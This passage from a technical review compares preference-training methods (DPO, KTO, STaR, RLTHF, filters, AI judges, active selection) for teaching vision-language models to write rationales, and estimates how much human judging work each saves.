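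where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO needs pairs, but a judge who marks rationales produces separate verdicts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for verdicts of this kind. KTO is short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method starts from how much more or less likely an output has become since training began:

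r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The loss for a single output is then

accepted: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

rejected: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much accepted and rejected outputs count. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. An accepted output gets credit only for the rise in its probability beyond this drift. Measuring the drift exactly would require constant sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the output for another prompt.

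### Two rationales about a giraffe

Suppose the judge accepts "it has a long neck" and rejects "it is a giraffe". Before training, the model gives the first a probability of 2% and the second 20%. For simplicity, β, λ_D and λ_U are 1 and z₀ is 0. The table compares the losses before training and after two possible changes to the model. The KTO figure is the average over the two rationales.

| | Before training | Change A | Change B |
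| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "it has a long neck" | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Probability of "it is a giraffe" | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Loss from training on the accepted rationale only | 3.91 | 3.22 | 4.61 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| KTO loss | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In change A, the good rationale doubles in probability and the bad one halves. Their log ratios are log 2 = 0.69 and log ½ = −0.69, so the difference is 1.39. DPO's loss is therefore −log σ(1.39) = −log 0.8 = 0.22. KTO computes a separate loss for each rationale, and both are 1 − σ(0.69) = 1/3.

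In change B, both rationales become less likely, but the bad one falls by a larger factor. The difference between the log ratios is still 1.39, so DPO's loss is the same as in change A. DPO can therefore make a good rationale less likely, as long as the bad one falls by more. KTO's average loss also improves, but by less than in change A, because the loss for the good rationale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If training used only the accepted rationale, change B would increase the loss.

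Judges often disagree about rationales, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found, and this disagreement affects DPO and KTO differently. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the neck rationale and 40% prefer the other. With β = 1, DPO's ideal result multiplies the neck rationale's starting odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Its probability would rise from 10% of the other's to 15%, so the model would still usually give the rationale that most judges ranked lower. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the neck rationale would become nearly six times as likely as the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO, with equal weights, keeps moving the model towards the majority's choice in such cases.

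A weakness of KTO is that an example almost stops influencing training if its log ratio moves very far from zero in either direction. This helps when a verdict is wrong, since training puts little pressure on the model to fit it, but the model may also fail to learn correct but difficult verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for accept-or-reject data and for noisy comparisons, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons.

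In their tests, which used general instructions rather than rationales, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the accepted outputs. In another test they kept only one output per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. GPT-4, acting as the rater, preferred the KTO model's output to the dataset's own responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the result suggests that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO.

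KTO would have one clear advantage over DPO on Brack and colleagues' data, because it could also learn from items whose candidates were all rejected, although only what not to write. DPO could use an item only if it had both an accepted and a rejected candidate. However, with one accepted rationale per item in the first round on VQA-X, there would be about 600 rejections for each acceptance. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of accepted outputs is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of rejected ones, so λ_D would have to be at least 600 times λ_U. Their most extreme test had a ratio of ten to one. Discarding most of the rejections would be more sensible than using such weights.

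### Does using the rejected candidates help?

*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on explanations. It studies counterfactual explanations, in which a model edits a text as little as possible to change its own classification of it. If replacing one word changes the label from "sports" to "travel", that word evidently mattered. The model writes several edited versions of each text, and a program scores them on whether the label changed to the intended one, how decisively it changed, and how little of the text changed. The best and worst versions form a pair for DPO. A version identical to the original text becomes the rejected half of the pair.

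Wang and colleagues compared DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred versions alone, using four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, in seven languages. On average, DPO changed the label 1.3% more often, and its edited texts were 3.5% more similar to the originals. The gains were small, and on one of the two datasets fine-tuning alone changed labels more often for three of the four models.

The effect on copying was much larger. Compared with prompting alone, DPO cut the share of outputs that only repeated the original text by 58%, while fine-tuning on preferred versions cut it by 20%. Copying was the fault shown in the rejected examples. DPO seems likely to also reduce rationales that only repeat the answer, such as "it is a giraffe", because the fault is similar. But Wang and colleagues used no human raters, and a program can check a changed label far more reliably than it can check a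 rationale.

It isn't clear how many pairs DPO needs. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) had only 229 preference instances and used 80% of them to train a vision-language model to explain how severe a disaster is. *POVQA* (2025), which trained on pairs of rationales and answers about videos, treats DPO as optional and warns that small preference sets can make training unstable or improve one measure while worsening another.

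### Why easy items dominate

An item enters Brack and colleagues' explanation training only if at least one of its candidates is fitting. Suppose half of the items are easy, with a 20% chance that any candidate fits, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. With 25 independent candidates per item, 99.6% of the easy items enter the training set but only 22% of the hard ones, so 82% of the items in the set are easy. The bias toward easy items is worse if the model trains on every fitting candidate. An easy item then supplies five rationales on average and a hard one 0.25, so 95% of the training rationales come from easy items.

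Repeating the loop brings in harder items, but it also gives more weight to items accepted early. An item accepted in the first of eight rounds is used in all eight, while one accepted in the last round is used only once. The first 1,207 VQA-X items make up 34% of the final set, but if each round makes one pass through the accumulated set, they account for 45% of all the training on rationales.

For the photographs of immoral scenes, Brack and colleagues trained the original model once on all the rationales from two rounds, instead of continuing from the first round's model. This raised the share of rationales that human raters judged fitting on the test photographs from 67% to 77%. They attribute the difference to overfitting to the early examples when training continues from the first round's model. The automatic scores on the other datasets showed no such difference. Starting again from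 the original model is a remedy that requires no new judgements.

Another remedy is to vary the prompt, as Brack and colleagues did for ACT-X. Varying the opening of the rationale helped mainly in the first round, because the model becomes tied to the wording it was trained on, so they stopped doing so afterwards. They kept five phrasings of the question in the training data, since training on a single phrasing could be unstable.

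One could also keep sampling for the items that failed. If each candidate has a 20% chance of fitting, it takes five candidates on average to get one that fits, and if the chance is 1%, it takes a hundred. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured seven to eight seconds per explanation, so a person would spend over 12 minutes judging a hundred candidates to get one short rationale, which is longer than writing it would take. Resampling therefore makes sense only for moderately hard items or with an automatic judge.

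Relative judgements avoid leaving items out. In *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model write a rationale followed by an answer, and kept up to six dissimilar candidates per question. A scoring model compared every pair in both orders, because the order affected its scores, so six candidates needed 30 comparisons. They combined the results with the vision-language model's own confidence in each candidate, then trained that model with DPO on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones. They repeated this over several rounds, each time using the previous round's model as the reference.

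Every question can supply a pair in this way, even if none of its candidates is good, but training may then favour a bad rationale over a worse one. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues instead discarded every text for which no candidate changed the label, so their training set has the same bias towards easy items as Brack and colleagues'.

Wu and colleagues' training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall score on a general test of image understanding from 32.1 to 38.9. Six other preference-training methods, which mostly target descriptions of images, scored between 32.2 and 33.7. However, Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on nearly 20,000 rationales from a much larger model, so some of the gain may have come from that fine-tuning. The test measures whether answers are correct and doesn't assess whether people find the rationales convincing.

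### Whether to train on the rationale at all

All the methods so far change how likely the model is to write particular rationales, but Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) chose not to do this in *PALMs*. They trained five models, one per country, to predict which of two responses a person with a given age, education and political leaning would prefer. Another model wrote rationales for these choices, based on theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. Each DPO training example contains a rationale followed by a response, but Dey and colleagues masked the rationale, leaving its tokens out of the loss.

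Without the mask, the loss would depend on the probability of the whole text:

log π(rationale, response | x) = log π(rationale | x) + log π(response | x, rationale)

The mask removes the first term, so the model learns which response should follow a given rationale but gets no direct reward for writing that rationale. Dey and colleagues argue that many rationales are equally plausible for any choice, so optimising them directly would overfit the model to arbitrary explanations.

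That argument is strong for their data because the rejected rationales may be sensible too. For each pair, one rationale explains why the person chose a response and the other explains why they turned the other response down. Ordinary DPO would teach the model to avoid the second. In the giraffe example, by contrast, the judge rejected "it is a giraffe" because it is a poor reason, so training is meant to lower its probability. If several rationales fit the same item, all of them can go into the training set.

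Whether to mask the rationale also depends on what it is for. Dey and colleagues use rationales to improve predictions and evaluate only the final output. Their PALMs matched survey data and cultural norms from the five countries 8.59% better on average than the best competing system. Because this compares PALMs with other systems, it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Brack and colleagues want the model to produce the rationale itself. The answer is already in the prompt, so masking the rationale would leave the model with nothing to learn about explaining it.

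Other researchers have optimised the text of explanations with different kinds of feedback. *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025) applied DPO to the rationales of smaller language models on maths and commonsense questions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used it to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. It chose the preferred explanations by changing the responses and checking whether the scores changed as the explanations implied. DPO needs only a preferred and a rejected text, so a test like this can replace human approval.

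*Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) takes an approach between masking a rationale and treating all of it alike. It divides a long rationale into parts that describe the picture and parts that reason about it, and adjusts the strength of the preference training separately for each. This suits a long chain of spatial reasoning, where a model may describe the objects correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. It is less useful for a rationale like "it has a long neck", where the description is the reason.

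## Needing fewer human judgements: learned filters, answer checks, AI judges and selective labelling

In the first round on VQA-X, MAGMA could write up to 736,000 candidate rationales. One person judging each in seven to eight seconds would need about 1,500 hours. Brack and colleagues instead scored rationales by their overlap with a written reference explanation, which works only for items that already have one. Other researchers have trained small models to predict human verdicts, checked whether a rationale leads to the right answer, prompted general-purpose AI models to judge, or sent people only the cases that look doubtful.

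### Filters trained on human verdicts

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter for each of their two tasks. Each filter takes a question, the correct answer and a candidate explanation. GPT-3 again wrote five explanations for each of 991 CommonsenseQA questions and 1,000 SNLI pairs. The test items from the sampling study brought the total to about 6,200 explanations per task. Three workers accepted or rejected each explanation, giving about 19,000 verdicts per task. Most of the verdicts were used for training, and a fifth of the items served as the test set.

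The filter was T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. In training, an explanation counted as acceptable if at least two of the three workers had accepted it, while in testing all three had to have accepted it. In preliminary experiments, training on the looser standard gave better results on the strict one, perhaps because it supplies more examples of acceptable explanations.

At test time, the filter scores all five candidates for a question and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The table shows how often all three workers had accepted the chosen explanation.

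| How the system chooses | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter trained on one verdict per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% |
| Filter trained on three verdicts per explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

Selecting candidates with the filter beat selecting them by GPT-3's own probability by 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 points on SNLI. With perfect selection, the improvement would have been 30.0 and 20.4 points, so the filter achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement on CommonsenseQA and a third on SNLI. On nearly half of the SNLI items, no filter could have succeeded, because none of the five candidates had unanimous approval.

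The single-verdict version used one of each explanation's three verdicts, picked at random, which left about 5,000 for training. It did as well as the full version on SNLI and 2.5 points worse on CommonsenseQA, where results varied by about that much between training runs. Wiegreffe and colleagues doubt that the gain from three verdicts justifies tripling the work. With a fixed budget, it might be better to collect one verdict each on three times as many explanations, though they didn't test this.

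Workers who had not taken part in the earlier tasks then judged the SNLI test set again. By their judgements, the filter succeeded on 35.0% of items and GPT-3's probability on 31.6%, so the filter's advantage was only half as large as before. The filter may have partly learned the earlier workers' preferences.

The filter given only the explanation, without the question or answer, did far better than chance, so an acceptable explanation must be partly recognisable from its style. In a separate study, raters' overall verdicts correlated most with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with whether the explanation added new information (0.05). Even so, the full filter did more than pick well-written sentences. When it chose a different explanation from the greedy one, that explanation more often added information and supported the answer, but was less grammatical.

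One CommonsenseQA question is where you would find an auditorium with only a single person speaking, and the answer is "university campus". GPT-3's most probable explanation was that a single person speaking in an auditorium is likely to be giving a lecture, with no mention of a campus. The filter chose an explanation that universities often use their auditoriums for lectures, which all three workers had accepted.

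Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked people to compare GPT-3's explanations with the human-written ones in the datasets. The table gives the share of votes for GPT-3, then the share for the human text. The remaining votes were ties. Each column covers 250 items per dataset, with three votes on each.

| Dataset | Prompts with crowd-written examples | Prompts with the researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and the filter |
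| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 44.8% to 20.3% | 78.9% to 7.2% | 93.5% to 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% to 52.7% | 45.7% to 44.5% | 70.1% to 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% to 63.6% | 40.7% to 49.6% | 43.2% to 49.9% |

The filter produced large gains on both CommonsenseQA datasets but no clear gain on e-SNLI. It replaced the greedy explanation for 62% of the CommonsenseQA items but only 36% of the SNLI items, which also had fewer good candidates.

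The ECQA result is weaker than it looks because the voters, though they favoured GPT-3 overall, hardly agreed on which of its explanations were better than the human ones. Krippendorff's alpha for their votes was 0.05, barely above chance. Raters in another study often marked ECQA's explanations, which also cover the wrong options, as containing too much information, so some voters may have chosen GPT-3's explanations because they were shorter.

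The idea for the filter came from *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-3 to build a collection of everyday if-then knowledge, such as "if X starts running, X gets in shape". The researchers took 100 good events from an existing human-written collection as examples, and GPT-3 produced 165,000 new ones. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences of each of seven kinds for every event, such as what X wants afterwards or what might prevent the event. After the researchers removed duplicates and broken entries, 6.46 million statements remained. They estimate the cost at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the 609,000 comparable statements in the human-written collection.

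They trained a filter, which they call a critic, on human judgements of GPT-3's statements. Filtering changes the distribution of statements to

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) · A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the critic predicts that statement x is correct and 0 if not. A stricter critic left fewer statements, but they were of better quality, and a small model trained on them also improved. That model produced better commonsense statements than GPT-3 at a hundredth of its size. The filter can't take all the credit, because models trained on the unfiltered statements also outperformed GPT-3.

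West and colleagues could drop any statement for which A(x) was 0. But if A(x) is 0 for every candidate rationale for an item, the system has to return the least bad one or generate more.

### Checking the answer instead of the reason

If a model writes its rationale before its answer, a program can check the answer and nobody has to judge the rationale. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model in this way. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner, and each round has four steps:

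1. Show the model a few worked examples and a training question, and let it write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the one in the dataset.
3. For every question it got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the kept rationales, with the hints removed from the prompts.

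The next round starts with the tuned model, and training stops when accuracy no longer improves. For CommonsenseQA, the method needed ten written rationales and the dataset's 9,741 training questions with their answers.

The hints bring harder questions into the training set, because reasoning backwards from a known answer is easier than finding the answer. On addition, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in its prompt. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, while a version trained on sums without the working reached 76.3%.

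On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with STaR answered 72.5% of questions correctly, almost the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. GPT-J trained to answer directly, without rationales, reached 60.0%. STaR therefore improved the answers, but correct answers still reveal little about the rationales. Because GPT-J could get most of these questions right without giving any reason, a poor rationale can easily come before a correct answer.

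Guessing makes this worse. Suppose a share s of the rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the others end in a random guess among k options. The share of unsound rationales among those that pass the check is

((1 − s) / k) / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If s is 0.4, unsound rationales make up 23% of those kept for CommonsenseQA's five options, 33% for SNLI's three labels and 43% for yes-or-no questions. When the answer is a number with thousands of possible values, almost no unsound rationale passes by luck. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better on average, but acknowledge that there are many poor ones in tasks where guessing often succeeds.

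The check is weakest when the model has received a hint, because the model can pass by repeating that hint. In one worked example from the hint prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out, and that "grocery cart makes the most sense". This mostly restates the question, but it passes the check. In Brack and colleagues' set-up, the correct answer is always in the prompt, so "it is a giraffe" would pass too, and an answer check can't replace the judge.

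Zelikman and colleagues discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. A later method, V-STaR, uses them to train a verifier, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). This filter learns from checked answers instead of human verdicts and picks the best of several solutions. It raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on maths and programming tasks with Llama 2 models. A wrong method rarely gives the right result on these tasks, so the verifier's labels are fairly reliable. The same training on yes-or-no questions would teach it to approve many bad reasons.

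### AI judges

An AI judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the question, the candidates and a description of what makes a candidate good. It needs no training data and returns a verdict, often with a reason. How useful it is depends on how often it agrees with people.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, compared AI judges with human annotators on responses to questions about images and videos. Their dataset has about 30,000 questions with responses from several models. More than 50 annotators worked on it for two months, and eight experts checked their work. The annotators scored each response for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, ranked the responses and wrote their reasons. Questions with long responses took over eight minutes each on average.

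The researchers built a test set of 170 response pairs from a few questions of each kind. They measured how often a judge picked the response that people preferred, and how often it got every pair for a question right. The table gives both figures for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the new dataset.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o: single pairs | GPT-4o: all pairs for a question | Trained reward model: single pairs | Trained reward model: all pairs for a question |
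| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Video | 80% | 60% | 92% | 80% |
| Safety | 72% | 33% | 66% | 17% |
| Multiple choice | 69% | 20% | 93% | 70% |
| Short answers | 56% | 40% | 71% | 50% |
| All | 74% | 50% | 85% | 67% |

GPT-4o did about as well on text. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), it agreed with the reference labels 74.7% of the time for conversations with an assistant and 78.8% for summaries. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so all these figures describe the AI judges of 2024. They also concern whole responses rather than rationales. A rationale such as "it has long legs and neck" is most like the short answers, where GPT-4o did barely better than chance, but that category contains only a few dozen pairs.

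Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that people should do the annotation, because the differences between good responses are often subtle and models miss small errors in how a response describes a picture. They also found that models handle faulty questions badly. When a geometry question didn't give enough information to work out the length of a side, GPT-4o ranked a response with an incorrect answer first, while the human annotators noticed that the question had no solution. When a question didn't match its multiple-choice options, GPT-4o still ranked the responses and gave a logical-sounding reason. The annotators rejected every response and wrote their own.

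When all the responses to a question were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to one of them to make a bad example. An AI judge that only ranks can't add a correct response to a set of responses that are all poor. But annotators who write correct responses are writing demonstrations again, which is the work that preference feedback was supposed to avoid.

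The reward model's results support using human annotators less clearly. The model beat GPT-4o on questions from the dataset it was trained on, with verdicts from the same group of annotators. On a benchmark by other researchers, it scored 50.2 to GPT-4o's 62.4. Zhang and colleagues say their model matches closed systems like GPT-4o on both benchmarks, but the second result doesn't support that.

A comparison of training data has a similar weakness. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved much more when the researchers trained it on their human-ranked dataset than when they trained it on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. But the responses in the human-ranked dataset came from other, often stronger models, so the difference could be due to the better responses as much as to the human judges.

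Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which writes a critique of each response before scoring it, benefited from the annotators' written reasons. A version that scored responses without writing critiques got all pairs right for 50% of the questions, the same as GPT-4o. Training the model to write critiques like the annotators' brief notes raised this to 57%, and training it on fuller critiques that GPT-4o had expanded from those notes raised it to 67%. With the annotators' own notes supplied at test time, the model reached 87%. It therefore worked best for people to make the judgements and for a model to write them up.

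### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If an AI judge is right three-quarters of the time, people need to correct only the remaining quarter, provided someone can find it. Xu and colleagues try to do this in RLTHF, which stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Each item is a prompt with two responses, and the label says which response is better. The method works as follows:

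1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A smaller reward model trains on these labels and gives each response a reward r.
3. The program computes a margin for every pair, Δ = r(response with the better label) − r(other response), and sorts the pairs by it.
4. People relabel a batch of pairs with low margins. Where the margin is most strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
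5. The reward model trains again on the human labels and on the AI labels with high margins, and the process returns to the third step.
6. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset, which can then serve for DPO.

Under the reward model, a label with margin Δ has probability σ(Δ) of being right, where σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. For example, GPT-4o might usually prefer informative reasons but, for one picture, prefer "it is a giraffe" to "it has a long neck". The reward model, having learned the usual pattern, might score the giraffe rationale 0.5 and the neck rationale 2.5. The margin would then be −2 and the label's probability of being right 12%, so the pair would go to a person.

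This works only for mistakes that go against the AI judge's usual behaviour. If GPT-4o preferred circular reasons everywhere, the reward model would learn the same preference. The margin would be +2, so the pair would look settled and nobody would check it. To guard against this, people inspect a sample of the high-margin pairs at the start (less than 0.1% of the data). If they disagree with many of those labels, someone has to rewrite the AI judge's prompt.

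Xu and colleagues tested the method on general preference data, not on rationales. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains conversations with an assistant, where the better response is the more helpful or less harmful one. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with 6% of the human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with 7%. That is still nearly 10,000 human labels for HH-RLHF and about 6,500 for TL;DR, more than the 5,000 verdicts used for Wiegreffe and colleagues' single-verdict filter.

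On HH-RLHF, each human label for a selected pair raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair, and on TL;DR 5.3 times as much. How the labels were used in training also mattered. Xu and colleagues normally repeat every human label four times in the training data and leave out AI labels with low margins. In a test with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, as the AI judge, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds with both measures. With the same number of human labels but neither measure, it reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels. Without extra weight, the human corrections had almost no effect among the many uncorrected AI labels.

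These results need a serious caveat because the "human" labels were altered. Xu and colleagues collected no new judgements and took the labels from the existing datasets. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with labels already adjusted to fit one reward model, which are easier for another reward model to predict. In real use, nobody would have the full set of human labels needed for this adjustment.

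Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that the altered labels are better. They trained models with DPO on different versions of the labels, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

| Labels for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
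| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms full human annotation. It does in these figures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every comparison, and people might not have agreed with its choices.

For rationales, a pair could also have a low margin because people disagree about it. Workers often disagreed about whether an explanation was acceptable, and one person's label doesn't settle that disagreement. RLTHF would then use some of its human labels on the pairs where a single judgement is least informative.

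### Choosing which comparisons to collect

RLTHF looks for errors in labels that already exist. Active selection starts with no labels and tries to predict which ones would teach the model most. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, select both the prompts and the responses. They estimate the chance f(x, a) that response a to prompt x would beat a typical response from the model before preference training. Since the estimate is uncertain, they compute an upper and a lower bound for it, and score each prompt by

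α(x) = maxₐ f_upper(x, a) − maxₐ f_lower(x, a)

A prompt gets a high score if its best response could be either very good or mediocre. The program draws a large batch of prompts, keeps those with the highest scores and picks the response with the highest upper bound for each. A judge compares that response with a typical one, and the program updates the model with a DPO step on the results. The researchers get the bounds by running the model several times with random parts of it switched off and measuring how much its probabilities vary.

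Mehta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the worst-case error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. For language models, they have only experimental evidence. They trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters on four datasets and report gains of over 13% compared with random selection on a limited budget. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences and GPT-4o judged the outcome, so the experiments used no human judgements. They call their results somewhat noisy because they could run only a few repetitions.

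Swiss InfoGain, a method by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrows from chess. In a Swiss tournament, players meet opponents with similar scores, because a match between a champion and a beginner reveals little. The method likewise pairs the items whose comparison is hardest to predict. If item i would beat item j with probability p, it values the comparison at

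p(1 − p)

This approximates the entropy of the result. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 if one item would win nine times out of ten, so the even match is worth almost three times as much. After each round, the program updates the scores and forms new pairs.

In a simulation with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with the standard statistical model needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' true scores equally well, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer. The simulation included no people or language models. A formula decided each comparison from invented scores, with some random variation and ties.

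Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos' method would only partly suit rationales, because it assumes that all items can be ranked on one scale. The 25 candidate rationales for a picture of a giraffe could be compared with one another, but "it has a long neck" can't sensibly be compared with "there is a refrigerator", which explains a different picture. In the first rounds of training, when most candidates are unusable, a tournament would also use comparisons to rank candidates that a judge could simply reject.

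The formula also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a result can be hard to predict. Two rationales may have similar scores because people haven't compared them with much else yet, in which case another comparison is informative. They may also be equally good, in which case further comparisons only record which one each judge happened to prefer. Mehta and colleagues' bounds are better suited to separating these cases because they narrow as evidence accumulates, while p(1 − p) stays at its maximum however often people compare two equally good rationales.

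## How much human work preference feedback saves

All these ways of rationing judgements assume that judging rationales takes less work than writing them. Researchers often call preference feedback "data-efficient", which can refer to the number of training examples, the number of human judgements, or the time people spend. These can differ enormously. Brack and colleagues describe their method as using significantly less training data and "only requiring minimal feedback". Their benchmark results partly support the claim about training data, but not the one about feedback, because no person gave any feedback in those experiments.

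### Training examples

Brack and colleagues compared three versions of MAGMA on test photographs. One was trained on its own accepted rationales, one on the same number of human-written explanations, and one on the full human-written training set (29,459 explanations for VQA-X and 12,607 for ACT-X). The table gives their CIDEr scores after the last round.

| Dataset | Selected rationales | Score with selected rationales | Score with as many written ones | Score with the full written set |
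| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-X | 3,541 (12.0% of the full set) | 60.2 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| ACT-X | 2,387 (18.9%) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.0 |

On the VQA-X validation set, selection raised the score from 31.1 to 65.2, about two-thirds of the way to the 81.8 reached with the full written set. On the ACT-X validation set, it raised the score from 17.1 to 65.0, a little over half of the way to the full set's 103.0.

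Selection's lead of 2.7 points over an equal number of written explanations on VQA-X is best treated as a tie. On METEOR, an overlap score that also gives credit for synonyms, the selected rationales were 2.5 points behind. The CIDEr comparison also reversed between rounds. On the validation set, the written explanations were 3.9 points ahead after six rounds and 1.8 behind after eight. These results don't support Brack and colleagues' description of their method as "a more effective approach for tuning foundation models than using truth data".

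On ACT-X, the gap on the validation set narrowed from 19.7 points in the seventh round to 7.2 in the ninth, mainly because the version trained on written explanations fell from about 82.5 to 72.2. Brack and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that a model overfits less when it trains on its own rationales. That may be true, but anyone watching the validation score would have stopped training before the drop. The second round is more informative, because MAGMA scored about 73.7 with 503 written explanations, well above anything selection achieved in nine rounds.

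The choice of items to explain also matters. In the one-round test on VQA-X, written explanations of 1,207 random items gave a score of 64.5, while the main experiment needed eight rounds and 3,541 selected rationales to reach 65.2. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the one-round test left out the plain questions that MAGMA is normally trained on alongside the rationales. The same 1,207 selected rationales gave a score of 48.9 in the one-round test and 44.6 in the main experiment, so the set-up alone can shift the score by several points. Even so, one written explanation of a random item seems to have helped about as much as three selected rationales on VQA-X, and more than that on ACT-X.

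### Judgements

A small training set can still require many judgements. The 80 rationales that met Brack and colleagues' strictest overlap threshold raised MAGMA's validation score on VQA-X from 31.1 to 42.2, more than 60% of the improvement that 1,207 rationales produced. But the program had to score the candidates for all 29,459 training items to find those 80.

It did so by comparing them with the written explanations, so the experiment needed the full set of explanations that preference feedback is meant to replace. It saved training examples but no human work. Brack and colleagues acknowledge this. They used the overlap score only to compare results on established datasets, and they intend the method for tasks that have no written explanations.

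The first round on VQA-X had up to 736,000 candidates for 1,207 usable items. A person judging all of them would have made about 610 judgements per usable item. At seven to eight seconds per judgement, the pace of Wiegreffe and colleagues' workers, each rationale would have taken over an hour. ACT-X had up to 1.6 million first-round candidates for 88 usable items, which would have required about 17,900 judgements per item.

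If the judge looks only at items that still have no fitting rationale, eight rounds on VQA-X take at most 5.4 million judgements, or about 1,500 for each of the 3,541 selected rationales. If an explanation takes a minute to write, one person could write all the explanations in the VQA-X training set in about 490 hours. That is a third of the time needed to judge every candidate in the first round.

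These totals are upper bounds, and the real ones would be much lower. A program can remove gibberish and duplicates, and a person can stop at the first rationale that fits. A person would also accept many rationales that the overlap score rejects.

If a judge needs 30 seconds to look over a batch of 25 candidates, the first round would take about 245 hours, or 12 minutes for each of the 1,207 usable items. If judges accepted at least one candidate for ten times as many items, the time would fall to 73 seconds per usable item, which is close to the time it might take to write an explanation. Under generous assumptions, preference feedback on MAGMA's first attempts might therefore have taken about as long as writing the explanations by hand, but it would still have required much more than minimal human work.

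With a trained filter, people judge only a sample of the candidates. The single-verdict version of Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter needed about 5,000 verdicts, or roughly ten hours of work, and could then score any number of candidates.

### The test with human ratings

Brack and colleagues used real human judgements only for the photographs of immoral scenes. They trained on 208 photographs and tested on 66, and again counted the top two grades as acceptable.

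| Version of MAGMA | Test photographs with an acceptable rationale | Test photographs with an excellent one |
| --- | --- | --- |
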